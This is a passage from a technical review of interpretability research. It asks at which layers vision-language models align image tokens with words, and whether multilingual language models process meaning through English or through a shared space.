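Nikankin and colleagues found that visual tokens come to resemble their text counterparts only in later layers. They argue that this is too late to help much, because the positions used to answer the question have already received information from the image in earlier layers. They tested this by back-patching, copying the visual tokens' states from a later layer into an earlier one and running the model from there. Without further training, this closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text on average.

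Back-patching is good evidence that later layers change visual tokens in a useful way, but weaker evidence that the useful change is a closer match to text. The patched tokens pass through some layers twice, so part of the gain might come from the extra processing.

### Reading visual tokens with the help of sentences

Studies may have missed similarities between visual tokens and text in early layers because of the tools they used. The logit lens compares visual tokens with the model's output vocabulary, and the simpler embedding lens compares them with its input embeddings. Neither set of vectors closely resembles the model's representation of a word halfway through its layers, after that representation has incorporated context.

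In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with words in context. They ran about three million short image descriptions through a language model and stored the words' vectors at eight layers. For each visual token, they found the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. For a patch showing a tall building, one of the closest vectors came from the word "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories.

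The LatentLens paper tested 15 vision-language models. Nine were built for the study by connecting one of three image encoders to one of three language models and training only the connection. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words closest to a visual token was related to the image. On average, it found 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. In those nine models, the LatentLens share was high even at the input.

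The difference is clear when an image contains writing. For a patch showing the word "couch", the closest match in LatentLens was "couch", while the logit lens could return "potato", a plausible next word.

The 68% depends on a generous rule. A word could count if it named something in the patch, described a related idea or named something elsewhere in the picture. For a patch of grass next to a dog, "dog" would count. The same rule applied to all three methods, so comparing them is fairer than taking the 68% on its own. GPT-5 agreed with human judges in 84% of 1,020 cases.

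LatentLens seemed to do worse in later layers of some existing models, including Qwen2.5-VL 32B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that a few stored vectors, called "hubs", were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension removed the hubs, and 50–80% of visual tokens were then interpretable across all layers of the three models most affected.

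The interpretability of image tokens depends partly on how the small network connecting the image encoder to the language model is trained. When Krojer and colleagues trained this network only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. When they trained it on captions, even DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone, gave largely interpretable tokens. The link between pictures of dogs and the word "dog" can therefore form in the connecting network, without an encoder like CLIP or SigLIP that has already learned it.

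### Early or late?

Results from other studies also conflict. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) connected a frozen CLIP to a frozen Gemma 2 2B and applied the language model's sparse autoencoders to the visual tokens. The features matched the images' content best in the middle to late layers.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this delay doesn't occur in every language model. However, the method it introduces trains the connection partly to make visual tokens easy for a text autoencoder to reconstruct, so some early alignment may come from that training.

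The most direct challenge to late merging in Gemma 3 comes from Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They took the vector for a text concept, such as "Jupiter", from a chosen layer, then adjusted an image's pixels until the model's representation of the image pointed in the same direction. If images and text were unrelated at that layer, the resulting image should look like noise. At layer 1, more than half the images showed recognisable features of the intended animal, activity or season.

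| Study | What it compares | Where images and text match |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Features of one layer's transcoder | From about layer 20 of 34 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | States on matching image and text prompts | Later layers |
| *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* | Text features active on visual tokens | Middle to late layers |
| Krojer and colleagues | A visual token and words from any layer | From the input |
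| Wybitul and colleagues | A text concept and an image made to match it | From layer 1 |

A finding from LatentLens could explain part of the conflict. Visual tokens in early layers were usually closest to words from later layers, often layer 8 or 16, an effect LatentLens calls the Mid-Layer Leap. The visual tokens themselves changed little from layer to layer. Suppose a dog patch enters the model already resembling the word "dog" as represented at layer 8, after earlier layers have added information about the word's meaning in its sentence. At layer 2, the word's representation still mostly reflects its vocabulary entry, so the patch and the word look different and activate different features. By layer 8 they look alike, even if the patch has hardly changed. The growing similarity between images and text across layers may therefore come partly from changes in the text representations.

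This doesn't explain everything. Layer 20 in Gemma 3 4B is later than the layers where the leap usually ends. And if visual tokens changed so little, copying them from a later layer to an earlier one should have had less effect than Nikankin and colleagues found. Differences between the models may explain this. In the nine that Krojer and colleagues built, the language model was never trained on images, whereas the developers of Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3 trained theirs on images too. That training could make a model's layers change visual tokens more.

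The early layers of Gemma 3 4B may also contain joint features that Yang and colleagues couldn't recognise. They write that they lack a mature way to identify patterns, colours and other simple features there. Many transcoder features in those layers were rarely or never active. A transcoder also only needs features for whatever affects its MLP's output. If the resemblance between an image patch of a dog and the word "dog" doesn't affect an early MLP's output, the transcoder doesn't need a feature for it.

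The evidence for early alignment also has gaps. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their interpretations affect the model's behaviour. Wybitul and colleagues show that at least one image can match a text direction, but ordinary photographs of Jupiter might match it only weakly. Two fairly similar vectors can also activate different features, as happened with the autoencoders trained on CLIP.

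Visual tokens probably resemble related words from the start, while the model's computations on images and text become interchangeable mainly in the layers near the output. A stronger test would replace the visual tokens for a dog at layer 2 with vectors for "dog" from later layers of a text prompt. If the model could still answer questions about the animal, it would be using the early resemblance. If it could answer only when the tokens were replaced at layer 20, it would be relying on a match that forms later.

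Later layers can represent the image less well than earlier ones. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined the vectors that attention copies from visual tokens in three models. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, these vectors became better at outlining objects until about layer 15 and then much worse. A visual token in a late layer may therefore be closer to a word but contain less detail about the picture. The model may also fail to use information it contains. On questions about artistic style in one benchmark, the information needed for the right answer was present inside the model but missing from its output in a third of cases.

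### How a question changes the image

Most of these experiments treat an image as having one representation at each layer. This is reasonable when the image comes before the text, as in the prompts that Yang and colleagues used, because visual tokens cannot attend to a question that follows them. If the question comes first, the visual tokens can attend to it, so the image's representation can depend on what is asked.

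Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether text changes how Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B represent a picture that follows it. They made pictures of coloured shapes and put a question such as "How many green shapes are there?" before each one. They trained a simple classifier to tell from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, no better than guessing, and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the text before the picture was empty or only listed objects, accuracy stayed near 50% throughout.

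They next averaged the difference between an object's states when the question was about it and when it wasn't. This gave a direction that marks an object as relevant, whatever its colour or shape. In a picture with one green shape and a blue cross, adding this direction to the cross made the model count two green shapes. Such interventions changed the answer in about 60% of counting cases and nearly always for yes/no questions and questions about position. Random directions of the same size were less effective.

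Directions from one task usually worked on another, although those from position questions transferred poorly to counting. The directions also worked on photographs. When the model had to name the objects to the left of a bottle, subtracting the direction from the correct object and adding it to a wine glass on the other side made the model answer "wine glass".

In later layers, the question also changed how strongly the model represented an object's properties. Asking it to focus on shape strengthened the directions for shape more than those for colour, and asking about colour did the reverse. To see whether this mattered, Song and colleagues stopped updating the object's tokens from a chosen layer on. The model became less confident in the right answer, even when they did this only in the last few layers. But the intervention stops every change to those tokens, so it can't show that the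 stronger shape and colour directions were responsible.

Liu and colleagues found that putting text before an image improved the visual tokens on three tasks, including picking out the object that a phrase describes.

These results show a different kind of connection between images and text. The direction for relevance is information from the text that the model adds to its representation of the image. It isn't a shared dog feature, because it contains nothing about dogs. Since earlier text can change how the model represents an image, the layer at which a picture of a dog comes to resemble "dog" may depend on what the model has already read, and measurements from prompts that start with the image may not apply when the text comes first.

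### One dictionary for patches and words

Another way to find shared features is to train one dictionary on visual tokens and text together and see what each feature responds to. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that in LLaVA 1.5, an earlier vision-language model, images of a class and text about it usually share some of their most active features. The paper calls this result preliminary, and it needs a comparison with images and text from unrelated classes, which may also share some features.

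Liao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 114,688 features at each of four layers of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. For each feature, they collected the ten image samples and ten text samples that activated it most. One model described the active parts of the images. Another summarised what the images had in common and what the text samples had in common, then judged whether the two summaries agreed.

Their dog features show why the judgement is necessary. One responds to dogs in both images and text, and another to dogs with their tongues out, also in both. A third responds to pugs in images but to text containing the word "umpire". A simple count of what activates this third feature would classify it as shared between modalities, even though it has a different meaning in each.

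In the ordinary dictionary for layer 15, 68% of the features with a clear meaning had one meaning for images and one for text. The two meanings agreed in only 32% of those features.

Liao and colleagues used a monosemanticity score to measure how consistent a feature is within each modality. The score reflects how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another, based on their embeddings from a separate model, SigLIP 2. For example, if two dog pictures or two grass pictures have a similarity of 0.8, and a dog picture and a grass picture have 0.3, then a feature activated by ten dog pictures would average 0.8, ignoring any weighting for activation strength. A feature activated by five of each would average 0.52, because 25 of the 45 pairs would be mixed.

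The scores given earlier, 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text, come from layer 15 and describe the same set of features, those with a meaning in each modality. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary autoencoders treating each image patch as a separate unit, like a word, although an object usually covers many patches. A feature can then fire on patches that merely look alike. For example, a feature for a hat also fired on a black suit, and one for rice fired on a shelf of a similar colour.

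Similarity scores may also be on different scales for images and text. One model wrote all the captions from which the text samples came, under the same instruction, so the samples may resemble each other in style whatever they describe. SigLIP 2 was also given cut-out parts of pictures, which are unlike the whole images it usually processes. Comparing the average similarity between random image samples with that between random text samples would show how much of the gap is unrelated to the features.

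The researchers tried to improve the image side by grouping patches into regions. They put patches in the same region if the model's attention linked them strongly and they were close together in the picture. They then trained a structured autoencoder with two extra penalties. One encourages the patches in a region to use the same few features. The other discourages a feature from being active in several regions:

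$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{g=1}^{G} s_j^g\right)^2$$

Here $s_j^g$ is the overall activity of feature *j* in region *g*, *N* is the number of features and *G* is the number of regions. A single feature with an activity of 1 in each of two regions contributes (1 + 1)² = 4 to the sum, while two separate features, each with an activity of 1 in only one of the regions, contribute 1² + 1² = 2 in total.

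At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Part of this gain is expected, because the test regions came from the same grouping method used in training. The monosemanticity score for images, which is more independent evidence, rose only from 0.492 to 0.518. The dictionary also used fewer active features per token, between 180 and 215 instead of 256, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

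Whether the structured autoencoder finds more shared features depends on what one counts. Among features with a meaning in both modalities, a larger share had matching meanings. But at most layers, far fewer features had a meaning in both to begin with. Multiplying the two published rates gives the share of all features with a clear meaning that mean the same thing in images and text:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
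|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, among features with both meanings: ordinary | 29% | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| Matching, among features with both meanings: structured | 34% | 37% | 35% | 32% |
| Matching, among all features with a clear meaning: ordinary | 23% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Matching, among all features with a clear meaning: structured | 24% | 18% | 14% | 18% |

At three of the four layers, the structured dictionary has a smaller share of matching features overall. This may be partly because the method penalizes features for being active in several regions. If a picture contains two dogs in different regions, giving each its own feature incurs a smaller penalty than using one dog feature for both. Liao and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can separate individual people where the ordinary dictionary has one feature for a person, but it may be a drawback for someone looking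 for the feature that corresponds to the word "person".

The ordinary dictionary also provides evidence against late merging in Qwen2.5-VL, since about as many of its features have matching meanings at layer 5 as at layer 20. This count doesn't show whether the model uses those features to answer questions about images.

### Drawings made of text

A model can also connect words with pictures that are written as text and so involve no visual tokens. People can draw a face with keyboard characters, known as ASCII art, or with SVG code, which describes an image as a list of shapes. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, which they describe as preliminary work, studied how Anthropic's Claude models represent such drawings. They removed any comments or labels that would identify what the drawings showed.

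In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature responded to the eyes of an ASCII face, to the circles that represented eyes in SVG code and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. It responded to an "@" below the top of an ASCII head but not to an "@" alone. A circle in SVG code activated it only if an earlier circle represented the face. The activation disappeared when the eyes came before the face in the code, presumably because the model hadn't yet read anything to suggest that they were eyes.

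The model could also misidentify a shape. In an SVG drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths responded to the curves that formed the mouth. After the researchers moved the code for those curves away from the code for the eyes, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar.

Tarng and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 an SVG drawing of a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Suppressing a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, while suppressing it less strongly produced a straight mouth. Strengthening a feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. The researchers had found these features using ordinary sentences, so the same features affect both words and drawings.

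This is stronger evidence of a shared effect than most experiments with photographs provide, but the case is easier because prose, SVG code and ASCII art all enter the model as text tokens, and the model learned all three by predicting text. The study doesn't show whether the eye feature would also respond to a photograph of an eye. Some features in Claude models, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, do respond to both text and images.

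### From words and images to actions

Vision-language-action models use images and written instructions to control robots. They often combine a vision-language model with a second network that produces the movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions given to two of these models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and used patching to see where the changes affected the second network. Deleting the instruction or reversing a direction in it, such as "left" to "right", had a strong effect. Replacing an object's name with the name of something not in the scene had comparatively little effect, which suggests that the models may often use the image alone to choose what to pick up. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were mainly in the early layers where the second network reads from the vision-language model, while in π0.5 they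 were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. The researchers measured how far the predicted movements departed from a recorded demonstration of the original task, which shows whether the instruction influenced the movements but not whether the model understood it correctly. Even if the vision-language model uses one feature for both a picture of a cup and the word "cup", the second network may make little use of the word.

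## Shared meaning across languages and the role of English

Language models trained mostly on English can still answer questions in French or Chinese. A popular explanation is that they use English as a pivot language, translating the question into English, working out the answer and translating it back. There are two main alternatives. A model might represent meanings in a form that belongs to no single language, even if that form is closer to English than to other languages. Or it might have separate features and circuits for each language, and make little use of the English ones when processing French.

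| | Translation into English | Shared space near English | Separate machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer features for a French sentence and its English translation | Nearly all the same | Mostly the same | Mostly different |
| Distinctions that English doesn't make | Lost, or stored apart from the translation | Part of the shared space | Part of that language's machinery |
| English words decoded from the middle layers | Yes | Yes | No |
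| A model trained without English | Needs another pivot language | Still forms a shared space | Has no shared space |

For example, French has two words for "you", the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous". A model that translated both into English would lose the difference in formality unless it stored that separately.

Much of the early evidence consists of English words decoded from the middle layers. This is evidence against separate machinery for each language, but it can't show whether the model translates into English or uses a shared space that lies near English, because either would produce the same result.

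### English words in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) started this debate with an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" ("flower"). The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly.

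In the largest, 80-layer model, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and stayed higher until about layer 70, when the Chinese word overtook it. When the model translated "fleur" to "花", the lens therefore returned "flower" in between, although the prompt contained no English. The same pattern appeared in the smaller models and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

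Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, moved from single words to whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya, which had the lowest figure, was also trained on the widest range of languages.

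The lens often returned an English equivalent before the model wrote a noun or verb, but in Llama and Aya it rarely did so for articles and prepositions. In one Dutch sentence from Llama, it returned "growing" several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("grow"), but it didn't return "and" before "en". This fits poorly with the translation hypothesis, because a model that composed its sentences in English should have produced a word as easy to translate as "and".

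Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. The researchers conclude that the models choose words for these topics in English. Alternatively, all languages may share one direction for each topic, and English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of it because the models know English best. The dataset had only ten sentences per word in each language, so noise could matter. If French vectors computed from a hundred sentences worked as well as the English ones, noise would be the better explanation.

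Another of their results is more consistent with a shared space. They mixed the model's internal states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch, in varying proportions. Accuracy on such questions stayed between the levels for the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed. The states therefore seem to encode the fact and the language separately.

### Why decoding English words doesn't show thinking in English

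Wendler and colleagues themselves didn't conclude that Llama 2 translates into English. They pointed out that the logit lens only detects the part of a state that lies along the vectors for output tokens. To see how large this part is, they defined a quantity called token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here *h* is the state, and $u_s$ and $u_t$ are the output vectors of tokens *s* and *t*. The numerator measures how closely the state aligns with the vocabulary, and the denominator measures the same for a typical token. The token energy was about 20% up to layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. While the lens was returning "flower", most of the state lay in directions that the lens can't decode, which may hold the context or the language of the answer.

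The part of the state that the logit lens decodes could also be neutral between languages. Suppose the output vector for "flower" is 0.8 times a flower direction plus 0.6 times an English direction, and the vector for "花" is 0.5 times the flower direction plus 0.87 times a Chinese direction, with all three directions perpendicular. A state consisting only of the flower direction at strength 20 gives logits of 16 for "flower" and 10 for "花". The logit lens then makes the English word about 400 times as likely, though the state has no English component. If later layers add the Chinese direction at a strength of 7 or more, "花" becomes the more likely word. Wendler and colleagues propose essentially this account, arguing that English tokens lie closest to the concepts because the model was trained on so much English text.

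The model's use of English as an intermediate step may also depend partly on which words have a token of their own. All the Chinese test words were single tokens by design, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were. When the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside that of its English equivalent, whereas in the other languages the English word's probability rose first.

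### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models have a shared space, or hub, for every kind of input, including images, sound and computer code. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates information from areas specialised for functions such as sight and hearing. In a language model, the early layers would map an input into the hub, the middle layers would work on its meaning, and the last layers would turn the result into the required output. Under this hypothesis, inputs with the same meaning should have similar representations, and the words that best describe those representations should come from the model's dominant training language.

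To test the first part, Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. They required a translation to be closer to the original than an unrelated sentence is:

$$\text{sim}(h_{\text{Chinese}}, h_{\text{translation}}) > \text{sim}(h_{\text{Chinese}}, h_{\text{unrelated}})$$

This held most clearly in the middle layers. But it is a weak test, because a model with separate Chinese and English features could also pass if the two sets pointed in roughly similar directions, as the image and text features in CLIP do.

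The second part provides better evidence about English because it includes models with other dominant languages. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, Chinese text passed through a stage in which the logit lens returned mostly English. In Baichuan 2, which learned mainly from Chinese, English text passed through a Chinese stage. English therefore plays this role only because of its share of the training data.

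BLOOM, a model trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, had no clear intermediate language, and the logit lens mostly returned symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet in its middle layers, the representations of translations were more similar than those of unrelated sentences. A model can evidently have a shared space that the logit lens does not decode into words, so the lens can overstate the role of English in one model and miss the shared space in another.

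Wu and colleagues also tested arithmetic expressions. In Llama 3, the state for "5+3" was close to that for "five plus three", as expected from their similar wording. It was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with other values, which suggests that the model represents the result. But sums with the same value tend to contain numbers of similar size, and the model may represent those numbers similarly before adding them. Comparing "5+3" with both "two plus six" and "two plus seven" would be a fairer test.

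When models processed code, the logit lens often returned plain English words for what should come next. In LLaVA, which processes images, and SALMONN, which processes audio, some states were also closest to tokens that were English words for the content. The logit lens probably misses a good deal in images, since Krojer and colleagues could interpret far more visual tokens by comparing them with words in context.

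Wu and colleagues also intervened in the shared space using English words, which changed the models' output for other kinds of input in the expected way. This is evidence that the models use the space and that the similarities aren't just a by-product of training.

### The opposite of "small"

Attribution graphs give more detail by showing which features lead to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the central part of all three graphs, the same features for smallness and antonyms led to the same features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and combined with the largeness features to produce "large", "grand" or "大", though English seemed to be the default.

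They also compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The Jaccard overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts.

These graphs are more consistent with a shared space of meaning than with translation through English, since the model got from "petit" to "grand" without needing an English word. But researchers choose the labels for features, and one they call "largeness" might represent the English word "large" if the model translates French and Chinese words into English before they activate it.

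A more recent Anthropic study found English words at the same step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Before the final output step, the new lens multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates how a change at one layer affects the last layer, now and at later positions:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

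The matrix $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token, and the average covers a thousand prompts. Each token then has its own direction at each layer, and a researcher can read or change that direction.

For a Chinese prompt requesting the opposite of "小" ("small"), the lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the model's components along "big" and "bigger" with components along "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from "大" ("big") to "长" ("long"). So the directions that the lens labels in English affected the Chinese answer.

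The study interprets this as the model thinking in English "in some sense". But the result would be the same if the direction labelled "big" stood for bigness in general. The label depends on which words the model tends to output across the thousand prompts. If those prompts were mostly English, even a language-neutral direction would get an English label. One could test this by recomputing the lens on Chinese prompts. If the same direction were then labelled "大", the English label would come from the prompts and not from the model.

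### Five languages, with and without English

Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models so they could vary the share of English in the training data, which was already fixed for the models discussed so far. Their larger models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and their smaller ones have 4 layers and about 69 million. At each size, they trained four versions with 90, 70, 50 or 20% English text and the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained a ninth model, with 12 layers, on only the other four languages in equal amounts. All nine models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each of the five languages.

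Even the 12-layer model trained on 90% English text learned to predict text reasonably well in the other languages. Only about 89 million of its 3.55 billion training tokens came from each of them.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and used the entropy score to measure how evenly each feature's activity was spread across languages. They averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that fire often. In every 12-layer model, the average was fairly low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B had a similar rise in the middle, but one version of the score jumped in its last layer. The researchers suspect that weak activations in the transcoder caused the jump.

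High entropy in the middle layers doesn't rule out translation into English, because a model that translated everything into English would have English features active on all five languages, and these would also score highly. The decisive evidence comes from the model trained without English, whose entropy rose and fell in the same way, with a peak around layers 5 and 6. This model had no English to translate into, and none of its four languages was an obvious replacement, since they had equal shares. This evidence suggests that the shared representation, which Harrasse and colleagues call a "pivot language", isn't a language in the ordinary sense.

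Attribution graphs for individual prompts mostly agreed. Given "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" in each of the five languages, the model trained on 20% English used groups of middle-layer features that all five languages share. In some graphs from the model trained on 90% English, the late layers had no group of English features at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model always works through English.

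The models relied on language-specific features, however, to predict the preposition that follows "It was a piece" or its French counterpart, "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"). Schut and colleagues found the same divide between content words and grammatical words using a different method. The features in the graphs were grouped by hand, and the graphs are examples that don't show how often each pattern occurs.

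### Is sharing a property of the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues call the emergence of a shared space "a fundamental architectural property", but their own four-layer models show that the architecture isn't sufficient on its own. Those models are transformers too, yet their entropy was about the same in every layer. The researchers suggest that the rise and fall in entropy needs a minimum model size.

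It isn't clear that depth makes the difference either, because the models also differed in size and training data. The four-layer models had less than half as many parameters as the larger models. They were trained on about 1.4 billion tokens of simple stories translated into all five languages, while the larger models were trained on 3.55 billion tokens of web text.

The small models might still share features, since sharing them equally in every layer would also produce a flat curve. They did learn all five languages, but they lack a shared middle stage between early and late stages specific to each language. That division follows partly from the task, because the first layer receives tokens in one language and the last layer has to produce them. Many features in the first layer respond to just one token, which gives them low entropy. A model with four layers may have too few layers between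 reading words and choosing them to form a separate middle stage.

The experiment is poorly suited to testing the claim about architecture, because the researchers varied the languages among the 12-layer models but kept the architecture the same. It supports the narrower conclusion that a shared space doesn't depend on English. To test the architecture, they would need to train models with different numbers of layers, such as 4, 8 and 12, on the same text. They could also train a 12-layer model on two kinds of material with no meaning in common, such as French prose and DNA sequences. If entropy still rose in the middle layers, the architecture would be a plausible cause. Otherwise, the more likely cause would be that people say similar things in different languages.

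### Late features that set the output language

If the middle layers share their features across languages, something must determine which language the model writes in. Harrasse and colleagues found a small set of features in the late layers that fire very often in one language, some on 50 to 100% of its tokens. These features draw on language information already present in the early layers and in the tokens themselves. They are often inactive at the start of a text, when the language may still be unclear, especially between English, French and German.

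To check that these features matter, the researchers switched off those for one language and switched on those for another, setting the new ones to the strengths they had on a translated prompt. The right word in the new language moved well up the model's ranking, but it usually didn't reach first place without further changes. These features are therefore an important part of the mechanism, but probably not all of it.

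A model's dominant language had fewer such features than its other languages. The researchers suggest that the model writes English unless other features push it towards another language.

The paper reports that 77 to 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, and that the other languages share up to 89% with one another. These figures are hard to use because the paper counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, which should almost never happen. The percentages must come from some other calculation, and they don't show that English acts as a point of convergence, as the paper suggests it does.

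### Why other languages still do worse

The models did better in English even when all five languages had equal shares of the training text, although a shared space should let a model apply what it learned in English to Arabic. Harrasse and colleagues trace the performance gap to processing before and after the shared layers, and to weak activation within them.

One cause is the way the tokenizer splits words. Arabic words took 1.97 tokens on average and English words 1.53, although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of both. Harrasse and colleagues also classified 89% of Arabic tokens as meaningless fragments, compared with 58% of English ones. For example, English "reading" became "read" and "ing", while the Arabic word for "radar", "al-radar", became "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The model's first few layers then have to reassemble the words before it can process their meaning. The researchers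 attribute the poorer splits to the structure of Arabic words, since their checks suggested that each language had received a fair share of the vocabulary.

Weak activation is the second cause. When asked for the opposite of "men", the models had two competing circuits. One used a group of features for men and women to reach "women", and the other copied "men" from the prompt. The men-and-women group was missing from the Arabic graph of the model with 90% English, but it appeared in the Arabic graphs of models with 50% English or less. Strengthening these features and weakening the copying ones restored the right answer. The researchers tried strengths of up to 30 until one worked, so the result shows that the features can produce the answer but doesn't measure how much of the original failure they explain.

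The third suspected cause is weak features in the late layers. The researchers trained the model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, updated the transcoder to match, and compared the features before and after. Most of the large changes were in the late layers, where features for the training language became stronger. They conclude that weak late features had been limiting the model's performance. However, training only on German makes a model more likely to write German whatever its earlier weaknesses, and that alone would strengthen late German features. A better test would strengthen only those features in the original model and measure how much its overall German performance improves.

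### Verb endings that English lacks

Translation into English would help least with grammar that English doesn't have. In Spanish, the verb "hablar" ("to speak") has a different ending for "I", "you" and "we". In English, all three take "speak", so a model can't choose between "hablo" and "hablas" by working out the right English verb form.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had already found some evidence that languages share grammatical features in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*. They used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts such as number, gender and tense, and found that the model often uses the same feature for a concept across many languages. When they removed only the shared features, the accuracy of classifiers that detect these concepts from the model's states fell to near chance in all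 the languages. This suggests that the model doesn't also keep a full separate copy of the concepts for each language, because the classifiers should have been able to use that copy instead.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* whether languages also share the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject. They studied 29 languages in six models. In the cases they tested, the verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages, changes only after "he", "she" or "it" in English, and doesn't change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish.

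Each prompt asked for a verb form directly, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". The researchers ran it with two different subjects and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other. For languages with endings, they measured how far each head restored the preference for the right ending:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

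Here Δ is the logit of the right ending minus the logit of the wrong one. The clean run has the right subject, the corrupted run has the other one, and the patched run is the corrupted run with one head's output replaced. For example, the Spanish verb "meter" ("to put") becomes "metes" after "tú" ("you") and "meto" after "yo" ("I"). If Δ for "-es" over "-o" is 3 with "tú" and −3 with "yo", and patching one head's output into the "yo" run raises Δ to 0, that head scores 0.5. The scores of all the heads form a map for each language, and the researchers calculated how strongly these maps correlate between languages within the same model.

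Among the 24 languages with verb endings, the average correlation was 0.59. On a related measure that also works for languages without endings, two languages with endings were much more alike than a language with endings and one without. English fell in between. In all six models, English was more like the languages with endings when its own verb changed, as in "he speaks", than when it didn't.

Their table of results also bears on the role of English. Two of the four contrasts they tested change the English verb and two don't, but the average correlation among the 24 languages is 0.59 in both cases. The languages share heads just as much for distinctions that English doesn't mark as for those it does, so their common mechanism can't consist of translating into English and applying the English rule.

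A correlation of 0.59 still allows for substantial differences between languages. The researchers also ignored the sign of each head's effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as shared. The prompts are grammar drills that explicitly identify the task as conjugation, so some of the shared heads may help the model follow that instruction and play no part in ordinary sentences.

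Gidi and colleagues also compared how heads that rank among the 20 most important in two languages divide their attention between the subject, the verb's basic form and the rest of the prompt. The average similarity was 0.93, which they take as evidence that the heads do the same job in both languages. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the heads give most of their attention to the rest of the prompt in any language. Going by the averages they report, even the attention profiles for languages with and without verb endings have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

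In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used full sentences in 15 languages to look for directions that control grammar. One such direction switches a model between "is" and "are" after "the man near the cabinet". Directions learned in one language also worked in others, much better than control interventions did, and worked best between languages with similar syntax. A model may therefore share grammar more fully between Spanish and Italian than between Spanish and Farsi, which none of the three hypotheses describes very well.

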